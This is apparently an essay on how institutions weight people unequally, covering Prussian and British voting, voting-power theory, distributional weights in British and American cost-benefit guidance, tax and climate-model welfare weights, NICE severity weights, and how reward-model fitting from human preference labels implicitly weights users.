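Parliamentary elections once used property in a similar way. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia sorted the voters for its lower house into three classes. Officials ranked the men in each district by the direct taxes they paid and divided them so that each class paid a third of the total. Each class then chose a third of the electors, who in turn chose the deputies. In 1849 the first class contained 4.7% of voters and the third class 82.7%, so a man in the first class had nearly 18 times the weight of a man in the third.

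Prussia's system of unequal votes ended with the revolution of November 1918, not because its supporters changed their minds. A reform bill had failed in 1910. The king promised equal votes in 1917, during a war in which poor men were dying for the state, but the lower house voted equal suffrage down in 1918. Alabama's legislature similarly left its districts unchanged for sixty years. People who owe their seats to unequal weights have an interest in keeping them, so the survival of such a system is poor evidence that it is justified.

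Britain gave up plural voting more gradually. Before 1918 a man could vote in every constituency where he held qualifying property. A law that year limited people to two votes, the second based on business premises or a university degree. The university vote was the nearest Britain came to Mill's proposal of extra votes for the educated. The Labour government abolished both kinds of extra vote in 1948, on the principle that each adult should have one vote. It also had a partisan motive, since the extra votes had mostly helped the Conservatives. Businesses still appoint voters in the City of London's local elections, in numbers that rise with their workforce. The City's defenders make an argument from stakes when they point out that far more people work there than live there.

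### Weight and influence

The number of votes someone has can be a poor measure of their influence. Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two parties can pass it, but no party can alone. The party with 2 votes therefore has as much power as either of the others. If nobody abstains, the result stays the same when parties swap their positions on the proposal, so this rule satisfies May's anonymity condition despite its unequal weights.

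A common measure of voting power is the chance that a voter's choice decides the result when everyone else is equally likely to vote for or against. In this example, each party is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. If one vote moves from the smallest party to one of the large ones, the votes become 50, 49 and 1. The party with 50 is then part of every winning combination and is decisive three-quarters of the time. Each of the other two is decisive a quarter of the time, although one has 49 times as many votes as the other.

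A member's influence also depends on the share of votes needed to pass a decision. The most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85% of the votes. The United States, with 16.5%, is the only country that can block them alone, so its influence over them exceeds its share of the votes.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 Lionel Penrose asked how much weight countries of different sizes should have in an international assembly if every *person* in the world is to have equal power. A citizen influences the assembly only by changing how their country's delegate votes. In a country with n voters who each choose between two options by tossing a coin, the chance that one person's vote decides the national majority is about

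√(2/(πn)).

The square root appears because the number of heads in n tosses usually differs from half of n by an amount that grows like √n, so the chance of a near-exact tie shrinks like 1/√n. The chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 1,250 with one million voters and about 1 in 2,500 with four million. Each citizen of the larger country therefore has half the chance of deciding how their delegate votes, so giving that delegate twice the power makes up the difference, while giving four times the power would overcompensate.

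Penrose's rule therefore requires delegates' power to be proportional to the square root of population. Giving them *votes* in that proportion only approximates this, as the example with 49, 49 and 2 votes shows. The rule also assumes that voters choose independently, which is rarely true of people who share a language, an economy and a press.

### Weights from expected welfare

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, start from a different aim. They look for the voting rule that gives the highest expected total of everyone's utility, counting each person once. Each country has one representative, and the assembly sees only the representatives' votes. If 62% of a country's people favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, accepting it satisfies a surplus equal to 24% of the population. The assembly can't observe this surplus, but it can estimate it from the vote. When preferences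 are independent across countries, and a "yes" and a "no" are equally informative, the best weight for country i is

w_i = E[sum of u_k over the people k in country i | the representative votes yes],

where u_k is what person k gains if the proposal passes, and is negative for someone who loses.

In their example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three. Each person is equally likely to favour either option, independently of everyone else. They get 1 if their option wins and −1 if it loses. A vote from a one-person country always represents a surplus of 1. In the third country, all three people agree a quarter of the time, for a surplus of 3, and otherwise split two to one, for a surplus of 1. The expected surplus is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5, with a threshold of half the total, so any two countries can outvote the third.

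| | Weights 1, 1, 3 | Weights 1, 1, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The third country alone | Any two countries |
| Expected total utility | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Cases out of 32 in which a minority wins | 6 | 2 |
| How often a person in a small country gets their way | 50% | 75% |
| How often a person in the large country gets their way | 75% | 62.5% |

Weights proportional to population produce a lower total here and let the minority win more often, even though they look like the fairest way to count people equally. This happens because a delegate casts all of a country's votes for one side, which leaves out the people who disagreed. The best rule still doesn't give everyone the same chance of success. Barberà and Jackson maximise the total, whereas Penrose equalised power, and the two aims can require different rules. For example, if the large country had seven people, its weight would be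 about 2.19, more than the other two countries' combined. It would then decide every vote, and people in the small countries would have no influence.

The best weights also depend on how much people within a country agree. Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of equal size. Members of a block always want the same thing, and different blocks choose independently. If blocks are the same size in every country, large countries have more of them, so more disagreement cancels out and the weights grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the weights are proportional to population.

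The two cases roughly match two proposals for the European Union's Council of Ministers, where each government has one representative. With blocks of a million people, Germany has 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, and France has 59 and a weight of 6.2. Such weights account for 96% of the variation in the Nice Treaty's weights of 2000, while weights proportional to population account for 81%. The draft constitution of 2003 used proportional weights. Neither match is evidence of what the negotiators were trying to achieve, since one can find assumptions to fit many sets of weights after the fact. Barberà and Jackson think reality lies between the two cases, because even Malta has more than one block but surely fewer than Germany.

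The general formula would give more weight to a country whose people care more intensely. The block model leaves intensity out by counting every preference as 1 or −1, partly because intensity is hard to measure and partly to treat people equally. A developer makes the same kind of choice of unit by giving everyone's rewards the same range.

The argument doesn't justify giving states equal weight in the Senate. California has about 68 times Wyoming's population, and the square root of 68 is a little over 8, so even with blocks of equal size California should have about eight times Wyoming's weight. The European Parliament's ratio of 96 seats for the largest country to 6 for the smallest is closer to a square root, but its members vote individually and can split along party lines. A large country's seats can then reflect disagreement among its people, which mostly removes the reason for giving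 it less than proportional weight.

Averaging rewards is like letting members of a parliament vote individually. The average already includes the gains and losses of people who disagree with the majority of their user type, so weights of this kind would be useful only if the developer knew each type's majority choice and nothing more.

Shirali and colleagues are therefore right about individual voters within one electorate, where laws that give one adult more votes than another have become rare. Their claim would be wrong if extended to collective decisions in general, because hundreds of millions of people live under a legislature that gives their votes different weights depending on where they live, and companies and international lenders routinely weight votes by money. Most defenders of these arrangements appeal to a bargain, a contract or the limits of delegation, and could accept that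 everyone's welfare matters equally.

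## Weights in cost-benefit analysis, taxation and health care

Governments also weigh people against each other when they decide which roads to build, how much pollution to allow and which medicines to buy. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis. Economists estimate the most each person would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm, add up these amounts, and recommend the policy if the total exceeds its cost. A dollar counts the same no matter who would pay it, so the method appears to weight people equally.

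### The weights in a sum of dollars

Suppose again that a person's welfare is the square root of their income. An extra $100 then adds about 0.50 points of welfare for someone who earns $10,000 and 0.25 for someone who earns $40,000. A city can build one small park, either near the poorer person, who would gain 0.4 points from it, or near the richer one, who would gain 0.3. The poorer person would pay at most about $80 for the park and the richer one about $120, so the sum of dollars favours the richer person's street, although the poorer person would gain more welfare.

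The weights behind this result are easy to derive. Let u′ᵢ be person i's *marginal utility of income*, the welfare that one more dollar would add. If a policy raises the person's welfare by a small amount Δuᵢ, they would pay about Δuᵢ/u′ᵢ dollars for it. Adding up willingness to pay gives

Δu₁/u′₁ + Δu₂/u′₂ + … + Δuₙ/u′ₙ.

So each person's welfare has a weight of 1/u′ᵢ, the inverse of their marginal utility of income. In the example, the weights are 200 for the poorer person and 400 for the richer one. If a dollar is worth less to the rich, adding up dollars gives their welfare more weight. The same happens when a developer averages rewards measured in money.

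The U.S. Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, accepted this point in its 2023 guidance to agencies, *Circular A-4*: "Any approach to estimating aggregate net benefits uses distributional weights." The traditional approach uses weights that treat a dollar as equally valuable for everyone, so OMB considered it inaccurate to call such estimates "unweighted".

Someone can still defend the traditional sum by denying that it is meant to measure welfare. But they can't appeal to the presumption of equality, because counting dollars equally and counting welfare equally are both forms of equal treatment. Shirali and colleagues' factual claim is also ambiguous between dollars and welfare. Governments rarely give dollars unequal weights, but if marginal utility falls with income, they weight welfare unequally whenever they add up unweighted dollars.

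### Distributional weights in official guidance

A distributional weight multiplies each person's gains and losses in dollars to allow for differences in income. The usual formula is

weight = (median income / person's income)^η,

where η (eta) says how quickly marginal utility falls as income rises. At η = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and at η = 1 doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

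| Income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4.00 | 6.06 | 6.96 |
| Half the median | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Four times the median | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Suppose a regulation gives $100 to someone with half the median income and costs someone with twice the median income $150. The traditional total is −$50. With η = 1.3, the weighted total is 246 − 61 = 185, so the regulation passes.

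The British government uses this formula. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, sets η at 1.3, citing a review of international evidence. Analysts calculate a weight for each group from its median income, adjusted for household size and make-up. Weighting is optional, but analysts who use it must also present the unweighted estimates. If redistribution is one of a proposal's aims, or its distributional effects are highly significant, they should estimate how it affects each group's welfare. The Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so people abroad have a weight of zero, whatever their income.

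The Treasury also uses η to discount future benefits. Future generations will probably be richer, which is one reason to count a pound of benefit in fifty years for less than a pound today. As of February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting* assumed an η of 1.0, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If analysts also used 1.0 for distributional weights, a person on half the median income would get a weight of 2 instead of 2.46. It is hard to see why the value of an extra pound should fall faster with income when comparing households than when comparing generations.

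Applying weights also requires knowing who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits in one market pass through to others. A faster train to a poor town, for example, may save its residents time but also raise their rents. If landlords capture most of the gain, that part should not get the residents' weight of 2.46.

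In the United States, OMB's guidance, Circular A-4, has changed twice in three years. Under the 2003 version, agencies were supposed to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. They rarely did so in any meaningful way, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*. The 2023 version let agencies apply income weights with η = 1.4 and use the weighted result as their main estimate if they also reported the traditional one. It applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). The Food and Drug Administration published the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

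Less than a year later, on 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new guidance and reinstate the 2003 version, in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February. In April its director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 version, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

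The change of government explains the timing, but some economists had also criticized the weights. OMB had asked nine outside reviewers about its draft. *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) summarizes their reports as mostly agreeing that fundamental parts of the proposal, including the distributional analysis, were ill-advised, though this is one author's interpretation.

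### Lives and incomes

Even without income weights, American agencies use the same value of a statistical life for everyone, although rich people would usually pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk. This value is the total amount a group would pay to prevent one expected death among its members. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. OMB described using one value for everyone as a form of income weighting that had long been part of the traditional approach, and told agencies not to apply the new weights on top of it.

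The offset is exact only if willingness to pay for safety rises with income as fast as the marginal utility of income falls. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) social welfare function is not society's social welfare function* disputes this assumption. If willingness to pay rises only with income to the power 0.6, someone on half the median income would pay 0.66 times as much as someone on the median, and someone on twice the median would pay 1.52 times as much. Multiplying by OMB's weights gives 1.74 and 0.57, so preventing the poorer person's death would count about three times as much as preventing the richer person's. An agency that wants to protect everyone's life equally must therefore set aside either the weights or the evidence on willingness to pay.

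### Whether anyone can measure the weights

Hammitt (2026) argues in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that the formula can't be a measurement, although it looks like one. He separates how much welfare a dollar adds from how much that welfare matters, which prioritarians think is more when it goes to the worse off. The British and American formulas account only for the first, so they give dollars unequal weights in order to give welfare equal weight.

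Other economists treat the welfare that a dollar adds as a technical problem that data could solve. Hammitt goes through the methods and finds that each needs a strong assumption:

- *Safety.* If A would pay $20 for a small reduction in the risk of death and B would pay $80, a dollar is worth four times as much to A, provided that the reduction adds the same welfare to both lives.
- *Reported happiness.* Surveys can show how much a rise in income moves people on a 0–10 scale. This measures marginal utility only if every step on the scale is the same size, within each person's answers and between people.
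- *Risk.* People who avoid gambles seem to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Hammitt calls this inference logically flawed, and it fails for the reason that Sen gave against Harsanyi. Philosophers can repair it only by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their *welfare*.
- *Saving.* How people spread spending over their lives has the same defect, since they may simply like a smooth path.
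- *Taxes.* A progressive tax may reflect a belief that the rich need money less, a belief that their welfare matters less, or concern about incentives.

The problem gets worse if income affects people's welfare differently. Suppose that A's welfare rises linearly with income and B's rises with its square root. If we give both 0 points at no income and 100 points at $100,000, then at $25,000 A has 25 points and B has 50. We could instead assume that at a poverty line of $25,000 the two are equally well off and an extra dollar is worth the same to both. At $100,000 A then has 100 points and B has 75, and B is worse off than A at every income except the poverty line. We can't tell from their choices which comparison is right.

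Hammitt concludes that analysts must choose the weights by judgement. They may draw on evidence about happiness or on surveys of experts, but this evidence can't confirm or refute their choice. His argument also applies to the traditional sum, because weighting every dollar equally and calling the total a gain in welfare means choosing η = 0, which no data support either. An agency that uses equal weights because nobody can prove a value between 1 and 1.5 correct is still making a judgement.

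### Whether redistribution belongs to the tax system

Many economists accept that a poor person needs a dollar more than a rich person does, but still oppose distributional weights because they think taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave a well-known version of this argument in 1994.

Suppose a government can build one flood barrier. It would protect $40,000 of property in a district with half the median income, or $100,000 of property in a district with twice the median. With η = 1.4, the weighted benefits are about $106,000 and $38,000, so the weights favour the poorer district. But the government could instead protect the richer district, tax it $60,000 and give $50,000 of that to the poorer one, even if the other $10,000 were lost. The richer district would then gain $40,000 instead of nothing, and the poorer one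 would gain $50,000 instead of $40,000.

This argument is strong if the government makes the payment. If it builds the barrier in the richer district and never taxes anyone, the poorer district gets nothing, even though compensation was possible. The agency that builds barriers usually has no power over taxes. Taxing the rich and paying the poor can also discourage both from earning, and if too much is lost this way, building the barrier in the poorer district may be the cheaper way to help.

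### Welfare weights in taxation

Tax policy needs weights of its own. Let g be the value of a dollar left with top earners relative to a dollar of public revenue. If the government raises the top tax rate τ by one point, it collects one more cent on each dollar earned above the threshold, and the loss to top earners counts as g cents. They also earn or report less, which costs revenue. At the best rate these effects balance:

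1 − g = a × e × τ/(1 − τ), so τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a × e).

Here e measures how strongly reported income responds to taxes, and a depends on how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises at the top. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the best top rate is 73% when g = 0, 57% when g = 0.5, and zero when g = 1.

Economists traditionally derived the weights, g, from a utility function. In 2016 Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed treating them as an input that can express any view of fairness. A government could, for example, give little weight to people who would have worked if benefits weren't available, or more weight to people who are poor because of bad luck. The weights can then differ for reasons unrelated to how much welfare a dollar adds.

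Hammitt reports a proof by Itai Sher (2024) that weights chosen this freely can rank policies in a circle, so that one tax system is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first. To rule this out, the weights must be derived from an objective that adds up some function of each person's situation. Sher calls such weights "structurally utilitarian". Someone who wants weights to reflect desert or luck must therefore state an objective for whole outcomes, rather than assign each person whatever weight seems fair at the moment.

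One can also run the calculation backwards to find the weights that would make existing taxes optimal. With the same a and e, a top rate of 45% implies that g = 0.69. If income responds twice as strongly (e = 0.5), the same rate implies that g = 0.39. As with other weights inferred after the fact, these numbers don't show that any legislator valued an extra dollar for top earners at 69 or 39 cents.

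In 2020, Nathaniel Hendren found a use for such weights that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He estimated what it costs the American government to give people at each income level one more dollar through the tax system. Giving a dollar to the poor tends to cost more than a dollar, because some people earn less to qualify. A tax cut worth a dollar to the rich tends to cost less, because they earn more and pay tax on it. If the costs were $1.20 and $0.70, for example, giving the poor a dollar less would save the government $1.20, enough to give the rich $1.71. Using all American income tax returns for 2012, Hendren found that a dollar to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich.

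Given his result, the objection about taxes supports weights above 1 for the poor. If the tax system is the better way to redistribute, then a project for the poor should be compared with the cost of helping them through taxes, and that comparison requires such weights. Even someone who cares only about efficiency therefore has a reason to use them. These weights are much smaller than the Treasury's, under which a person on half the median income counts six times as much as one on twice the median. With a ratio of 2, the barrier in the poorer district would count as $80,000 and would still rank below the one worth $100,000.

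### Negishi weights in climate models

Some models of the climate and the world economy deliberately give rich regions extra weight. These models are used to find the emissions cuts that maximise total welfare over many decades. A model that weighted everyone's welfare equally and could move income between regions would transfer it from rich regions to poor ones until an extra dollar added the same welfare everywhere. The modellers wanted advice about emissions and regarded redistribution on that scale as politically impossible.

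They therefore chose weights that make the existing distribution of income count as optimal. This requires that moving a dollar from one region to another leave the weighted total unchanged, so wᵢu′ᵢ must be the same for every region i, and wᵢ must be proportional to 1/u′ᵢ. The economist Takashi Negishi had shown in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a sum of utilities with weights of this kind. Adding up gains and losses in dollars implicitly applies the same weights.

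Suppose two regions have equal populations, with incomes of $50,000 and $5,000 per person, and welfare is the logarithm of income. The Negishi weights are then 10 for the richer region and 1 for the poorer one. A cut in emissions would cost each person in the richer region $100 and save each person in the poorer one $60 in damage from storms and heat. Welfare per person would change by about −0.002 in the richer region and +0.012 in the poorer one. The cut passes with equal weights, because the total is +0.010, but fails with Negishi weights, because the total is −0.020 + 0.012 = −0.008.

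In 2011, Elizabeth Stanton objected that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions, and that most people who use the models don't know the weights are there. She argued that the resulting advice would be optimal only if global redistribution were impossible. Joshua Abbott and Eli Fenichel defended the weights in 2019 with a version of the golden rule, arguing that a planner who uses them weights other people's welfare today as he would weight his own at a later date.

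The modellers' reason doesn't seem strong enough to justify the weights. If transfers between regions are impossible, a modeller can forbid them in the model and still count everyone's welfare equally. In the example, no money moves between the regions, and the cut in emissions passes. A modeller who uses Negishi weights also counts the poorer region's losses at a tenth of their value under equal weights. The modeller works backwards to find the weights but then uses them to choose a policy, so the weights change the advice.

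### Age and severity in health care

Health services often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One year in full health is one QALY, and a year in a state that people rate half as good is half a QALY. The standard rule is that a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, so a treatment isn't worth more when its patients have higher incomes and could pay more for it.

Giving every quality-adjusted life year (QALY) equal weight does not give every person equal weight. Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone who will be in full health, but as 6 for someone with a lasting disability if each year with it is rated at 0.6. Disability advocates object that this makes saving the second person's life count for less.

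Two well-known schemes have departed from the standard rule. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life the world loses to each illness, used age weights in the 1990s. A year lived at age x had a weight of

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x).

The weight on a year of healthy life was 0.68 at age 5, peaked at 1.52 at age 25, and fell to 0.71 at age 70. Christopher Murray, who designed the measure, argued that young and middle-aged adults support children and the old, so their health matters to more people. He could add that everyone who lives a full life passes through every age. Critics replied that if usefulness to others justifies extra weight, a year of a nurse's life should count for more than a year of someone nobody depends on. The study never proposed this. The researchers dropped the age weights in the 2010 edition, published in 2012, because they wanted a simpler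 measure of lost health.

Another argument for age weights is based on fairness. The philosopher John Harris described the fair innings principle in 1985: everyone should have an equal chance to reach a reasonable length of life, and any years after that are a bonus. This principle gives children the strongest claim, whereas the burden-of-disease weights counted a year of life at age 5 for less than half as much as a year at age 25.

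The public is divided on whether a patient's age should matter. Hammitt cites a survey in which 2,000 French residents allocated a treatment that would extend an older or a younger patient's life by the same amount. About half gave it to the younger patient, a third treated the two equally, and a fifth chose the older one. Such answers would be weak grounds for abandoning a presumption of equal weights, but they also give it little support.

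England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new treatments, introduced severity weights in 2022. The weights depend on a patient's *shortfall*, the QALYs lost to the illness under current care, measured either as an absolute number or as a share of the QALYs the patient could otherwise expect.

| Weight per QALY gained | Share of expected QALYs lost | QALYs lost |
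|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 85% | Fewer than 12 |
| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

A patient who qualifies for different weights under the two tests gets the higher one. For example, a young adult whose illness cuts their expected QALYs from 20 to 7 loses 13, or 65%, and gets a weight of 1.2. An older patient whose illness cuts them from 7 to 0.3 loses only 6.7, but that is 96% of the total, so the weight is 1.7. An absolute test alone would have favoured the young. If NICE would pay £20,000 for an ordinary QALY, it would pay £34,000 for one that goes to the older patient.

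NICE's weights are a clearer exception to equal weighting than the Treasury's. The Treasury's formula is meant to convert different amounts of money into a common unit of welfare. NICE gives priority to the worse off by counting a health gain of the same measured size for more when the patient is worse off. The reason is public, and anyone could come to need the extra weight. But the health service has a limited budget, so paying more for severe illness leaves less for patients whose QALYs get no extra weight.

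That reason doesn't explain why the weight should be 1.7. NICE had previously given extra weight to treatments that extended the lives of people close to death, and it chose the new weights to have about the same overall effect on spending. The weights also rise in abrupt steps, so a patient who loses 17.9 QALYs can have a weight of 1.2 while one who loses 18 has 1.7.

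## Weights in systems trained on people's preferences

The British Treasury and NICE publish their weights, so anyone can dispute them. A chat assistant's developer may never write weights down, but its choices about data and training still determine how much each person's rewards count.

### Who labels, and how often

When a developer pools everyone's comparisons, each person's weight is proportional to the number of labels they give. Suppose the new answer gives 90% of users 1 point and takes 5 points from the other 10%, for an average of 0.4. The annotators mirror the users exactly, but each member of the minority labels three times as many comparisons as each member of the majority, perhaps only because they have more free time. The minority then supplies 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 25% of the labels, and the average over labels is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5.

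A developer can undo this by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator gave. This requires knowing which labels come from the same person, though a pseudonym is enough. To correct an unrepresentative sample, the developer must also know each annotator's type and how common that type is among users. Theorists often assume that neither problem arises. Gölz and colleagues, for example, draw their annotators at random from the users and have each of them label the same number of pairs.

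The choice of answers to compare also affects the ranking, because standard methods rank answers by their Borda count, which depends on how often each alternative appears. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and varied how often each option served as the alternative. This changed the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers also replace the annotators' labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward. The minority on each pair then has zero weight, however much its members stand to lose.

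### How standard fitting changes the weights

Unequal weights can arise even if the sample is perfect and everyone gives the same number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, discuss cases like the following. A new option gives 70% of people 1 point and costs the other 30% 3 points, so the average change is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks the new option 73.1% of the time and the second picks it 4.7% of the time. Overall, people pick it in

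0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6%

of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry reward that fits this frequency must give the new option an advantage of ln(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10. The developer therefore trains the assistant to favour an option that makes people worse off on average.

A larger loss for the minority hardly changes how often people pick the new option. If the minority lost 1,000 points instead of 3, the average would be about −299, but people would still pick the new option 51% of the time. The minority already rejects it in 95% of comparisons when they lose 3 points, so a larger loss can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

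Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for the weights in one special case. They describe an answer by numerical features, such as its length, and assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Let b be the list of a user's feature weights. If the differences in features between compared answers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the fitted list is proportional to the average over users of

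w(b) × b, where w(b) is the average of p(1 − p).

Here p is the user's chance of picking the first of two answers, and the average in w(b) is over the pairs. The variance of the user's choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone who picks either answer half the time, 0.09 for someone who picks one of them 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. People with more decided preferences therefore get less weight.

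The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution. Fitting a reward makes the average of choice × feature difference the same for predicted and observed choices. For a normally distributed difference X with variance 1 and any smooth function f, the average of X × f(bX) equals b times the average slope of f at bX. The weight comes from the slope of the logistic function, which is p(1 − p).

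Suppose length is the only feature and its differences have a variance of 1. A user with b = 1 has a weight of 0.207 and adds 0.207 × 1 = 0.207 to the average. A user with b = 10 has a weight of 0.039 and adds 0.039 × 10 = 0.39. The second user therefore cares ten times as much about length but has only 1.9 times the influence.

As a person's preference grows stronger, its weight in the fitted reward approaches zero, but the product of weight and preference doesn't. In the example with one feature, the product levels off at about 0.40, so a very strong preference counts for a fixed amount, much as a vote does. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that, in the limit, the fitted reward ignores the people who care most.

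This discount works against the choice-noise effect described earlier, in which averaging separately fitted rewards gives more weight to people who choose consistently. If they choose consistently because they care more about the answers, pooling everyone's comparisons undervalues what is at stake for them. If they are only more careful, pooling removes some of the extra weight that they shouldn't have had.

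Outside the special case, the fitted reward may not correspond to any sensible weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others about rewards that are linear in an answer's features. For some populations, standard fitting ranks one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This violates even the Pareto condition, and it could not happen with a weighted sum in which no annotator has a negative weight and at least one has a positive weight.

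### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

A better fit to the data can't always solve the problem, because two populations with different averages can produce the same data. The first population in the table is the one from the example above. In the second, everyone slightly prefers the new option.

| | Divided population | United population |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | 70% gain 1, 30% lose 3 | Everyone gains 0.104 |
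| Average change | −0.2 | 0.104 |
| A random person picks the new option | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| A random person, asked twice, picks it both times | 37.5% | 27.7% |

A developer who sees one anonymous comparison per person can't tell these two populations apart, no matter how many people take part, even though the average is negative in one and positive in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove (Proposition 5.1) that no method can learn how answers rank by expected reward without information about the annotators. The result holds for any continuous model of choice with at least two answers and two user types.

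This happens because the logistic function is curved. If the chance of picking an option rose in a straight line with its advantage in reward, we could calculate the average advantage from the share of people picking it. With a curve, the same share can come from many mild preferences or from a mixture of mild and strong ones.

The last row of the table shows why it helps to link two labels by the same person. It assumes that a person's two choices are independent once we know their type. In the divided population, someone who picks the new option once probably belongs to the majority and is likely to pick it again. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much users disagree, and add a correction for that disagreement to direct preference optimization. In a simulation with three user types, the correction moved the policy closer to the best one. The correction is approximate,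 though, and it worked better in the simulation when they made it stronger than their theory recommends.

Halpern and colleagues report that under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types. A developer could then apply any weights, equal or not. They add that the time a person takes to choose can reveal how strong a preference is. So a developer who wants to count everyone equally has to collect more information about people than one who ignores their differences.

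### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad and colleagues propose a way to learn from anonymous comparisons by making an assumption about how people differ. Their sign estimator selects a reward that ranks as many observed pairs as possible in the same order as the annotators did. Unlike standard fitting, it isn't designed to match how *often* people pick each answer.

The sign estimator works if people's reward gaps between any two answers are spread symmetrically around the average gap. Suppose the average gap is zero. For every person who prefers the first answer by some amount, another prefers the second by the same amount, so each answer wins half the time. Raising everyone's reward for the first answer by the same amount makes it win more than half the time. The answer with the higher average reward therefore wins most comparisons, and the estimator learns the correct order.

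Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for each answer separately, which doesn't guarantee that the gaps between two answers' rewards are symmetric. Suppose two answers have the same average reward, and three equally common types differ from that average by −1, 0 and 1 for the first answer and by 0, 1 and −1 for the second. Each list is symmetric, but the gaps are −1, −1 and 2, and people pick the first answer only 47% of the time. In their model with features, they assume that the whole list of feature weights is symmetric around its average, which does make the gaps symmetric.

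Exact symmetry is a strong assumption because it means that the average and the majority agree on every pair. It fails in the divided population example, where 70% of people are 1.2 points above the average and 30% are 2.8 points below it. The new option wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also favours it. The method therefore does not protect a minority that has much more to lose than the majority has to gain.

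Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers to users' requests, they asked a language model how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. They used these probabilities to estimate each person's rewards, and treated the average as the truth. Then they generated individual choices and compared the two methods:

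| | Standard fitting | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the fitted and true feature weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

An angle of 0° would be a perfect fit, and 90° would mean that the fitted weights were unrelated to the true ones. The researchers did not make the simulated preferences symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. It also did better than a method that sorts people into groups and fits a reward for each. However, the language model may have made the simulated people too similar, since their probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 percentage points on average.

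The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also called *The Sign Estimator*, adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard fitting. This is encouraging, but a method can predict most people's choices well and still get the average wrong, as in the divided population.

### Labels from every type

A developer who can ask someone of every type about each pair doesn't need symmetry. Shirali and colleagues prove that the developer can then learn the best policy by keeping only the comparisons on which all the types agree.

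Suppose two types are equally common. A gains 1 point from a new option and B loses 3, so the average is −1. Both pick the new option in 0.731 × 0.047 = 3.5% of cases, and both reject it in 0.269 × 0.953 = 25.6%. When they agree, the odds in favour of the new option are therefore 3.5/25.6, or 0.135. The natural logarithm of 0.135 is −2, which is the sum of the two types' changes in reward, 1 − 3. Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average, −1. This works because the chance of agreement is the product of the types' chances, and logarithms turn products into sums.

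This method discards 71% of the pairs in this example, and it assumes that types are equally common. To represent the 70:30 population, a developer could ask seven people of one type and three of the other about each pair, but all ten would agree on only about one pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly in this way must discard every disagreement. A more practical solution is to fit a separate reward for each type, average the rewards weighted by population share, and use the average to relabel the data.

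The researchers tested the agreement method by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter language model on real conversations with simulated preferences. One user type liked long texts, another short ones, and the third medium-length ones. For each pair, the researchers repeatedly drew labels from the three types until all three agreed, and kept that label. They compared this method with standard training, in which each label came from a random type.

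| Agreement with the true average reward | Standard training | Labels on which all types agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

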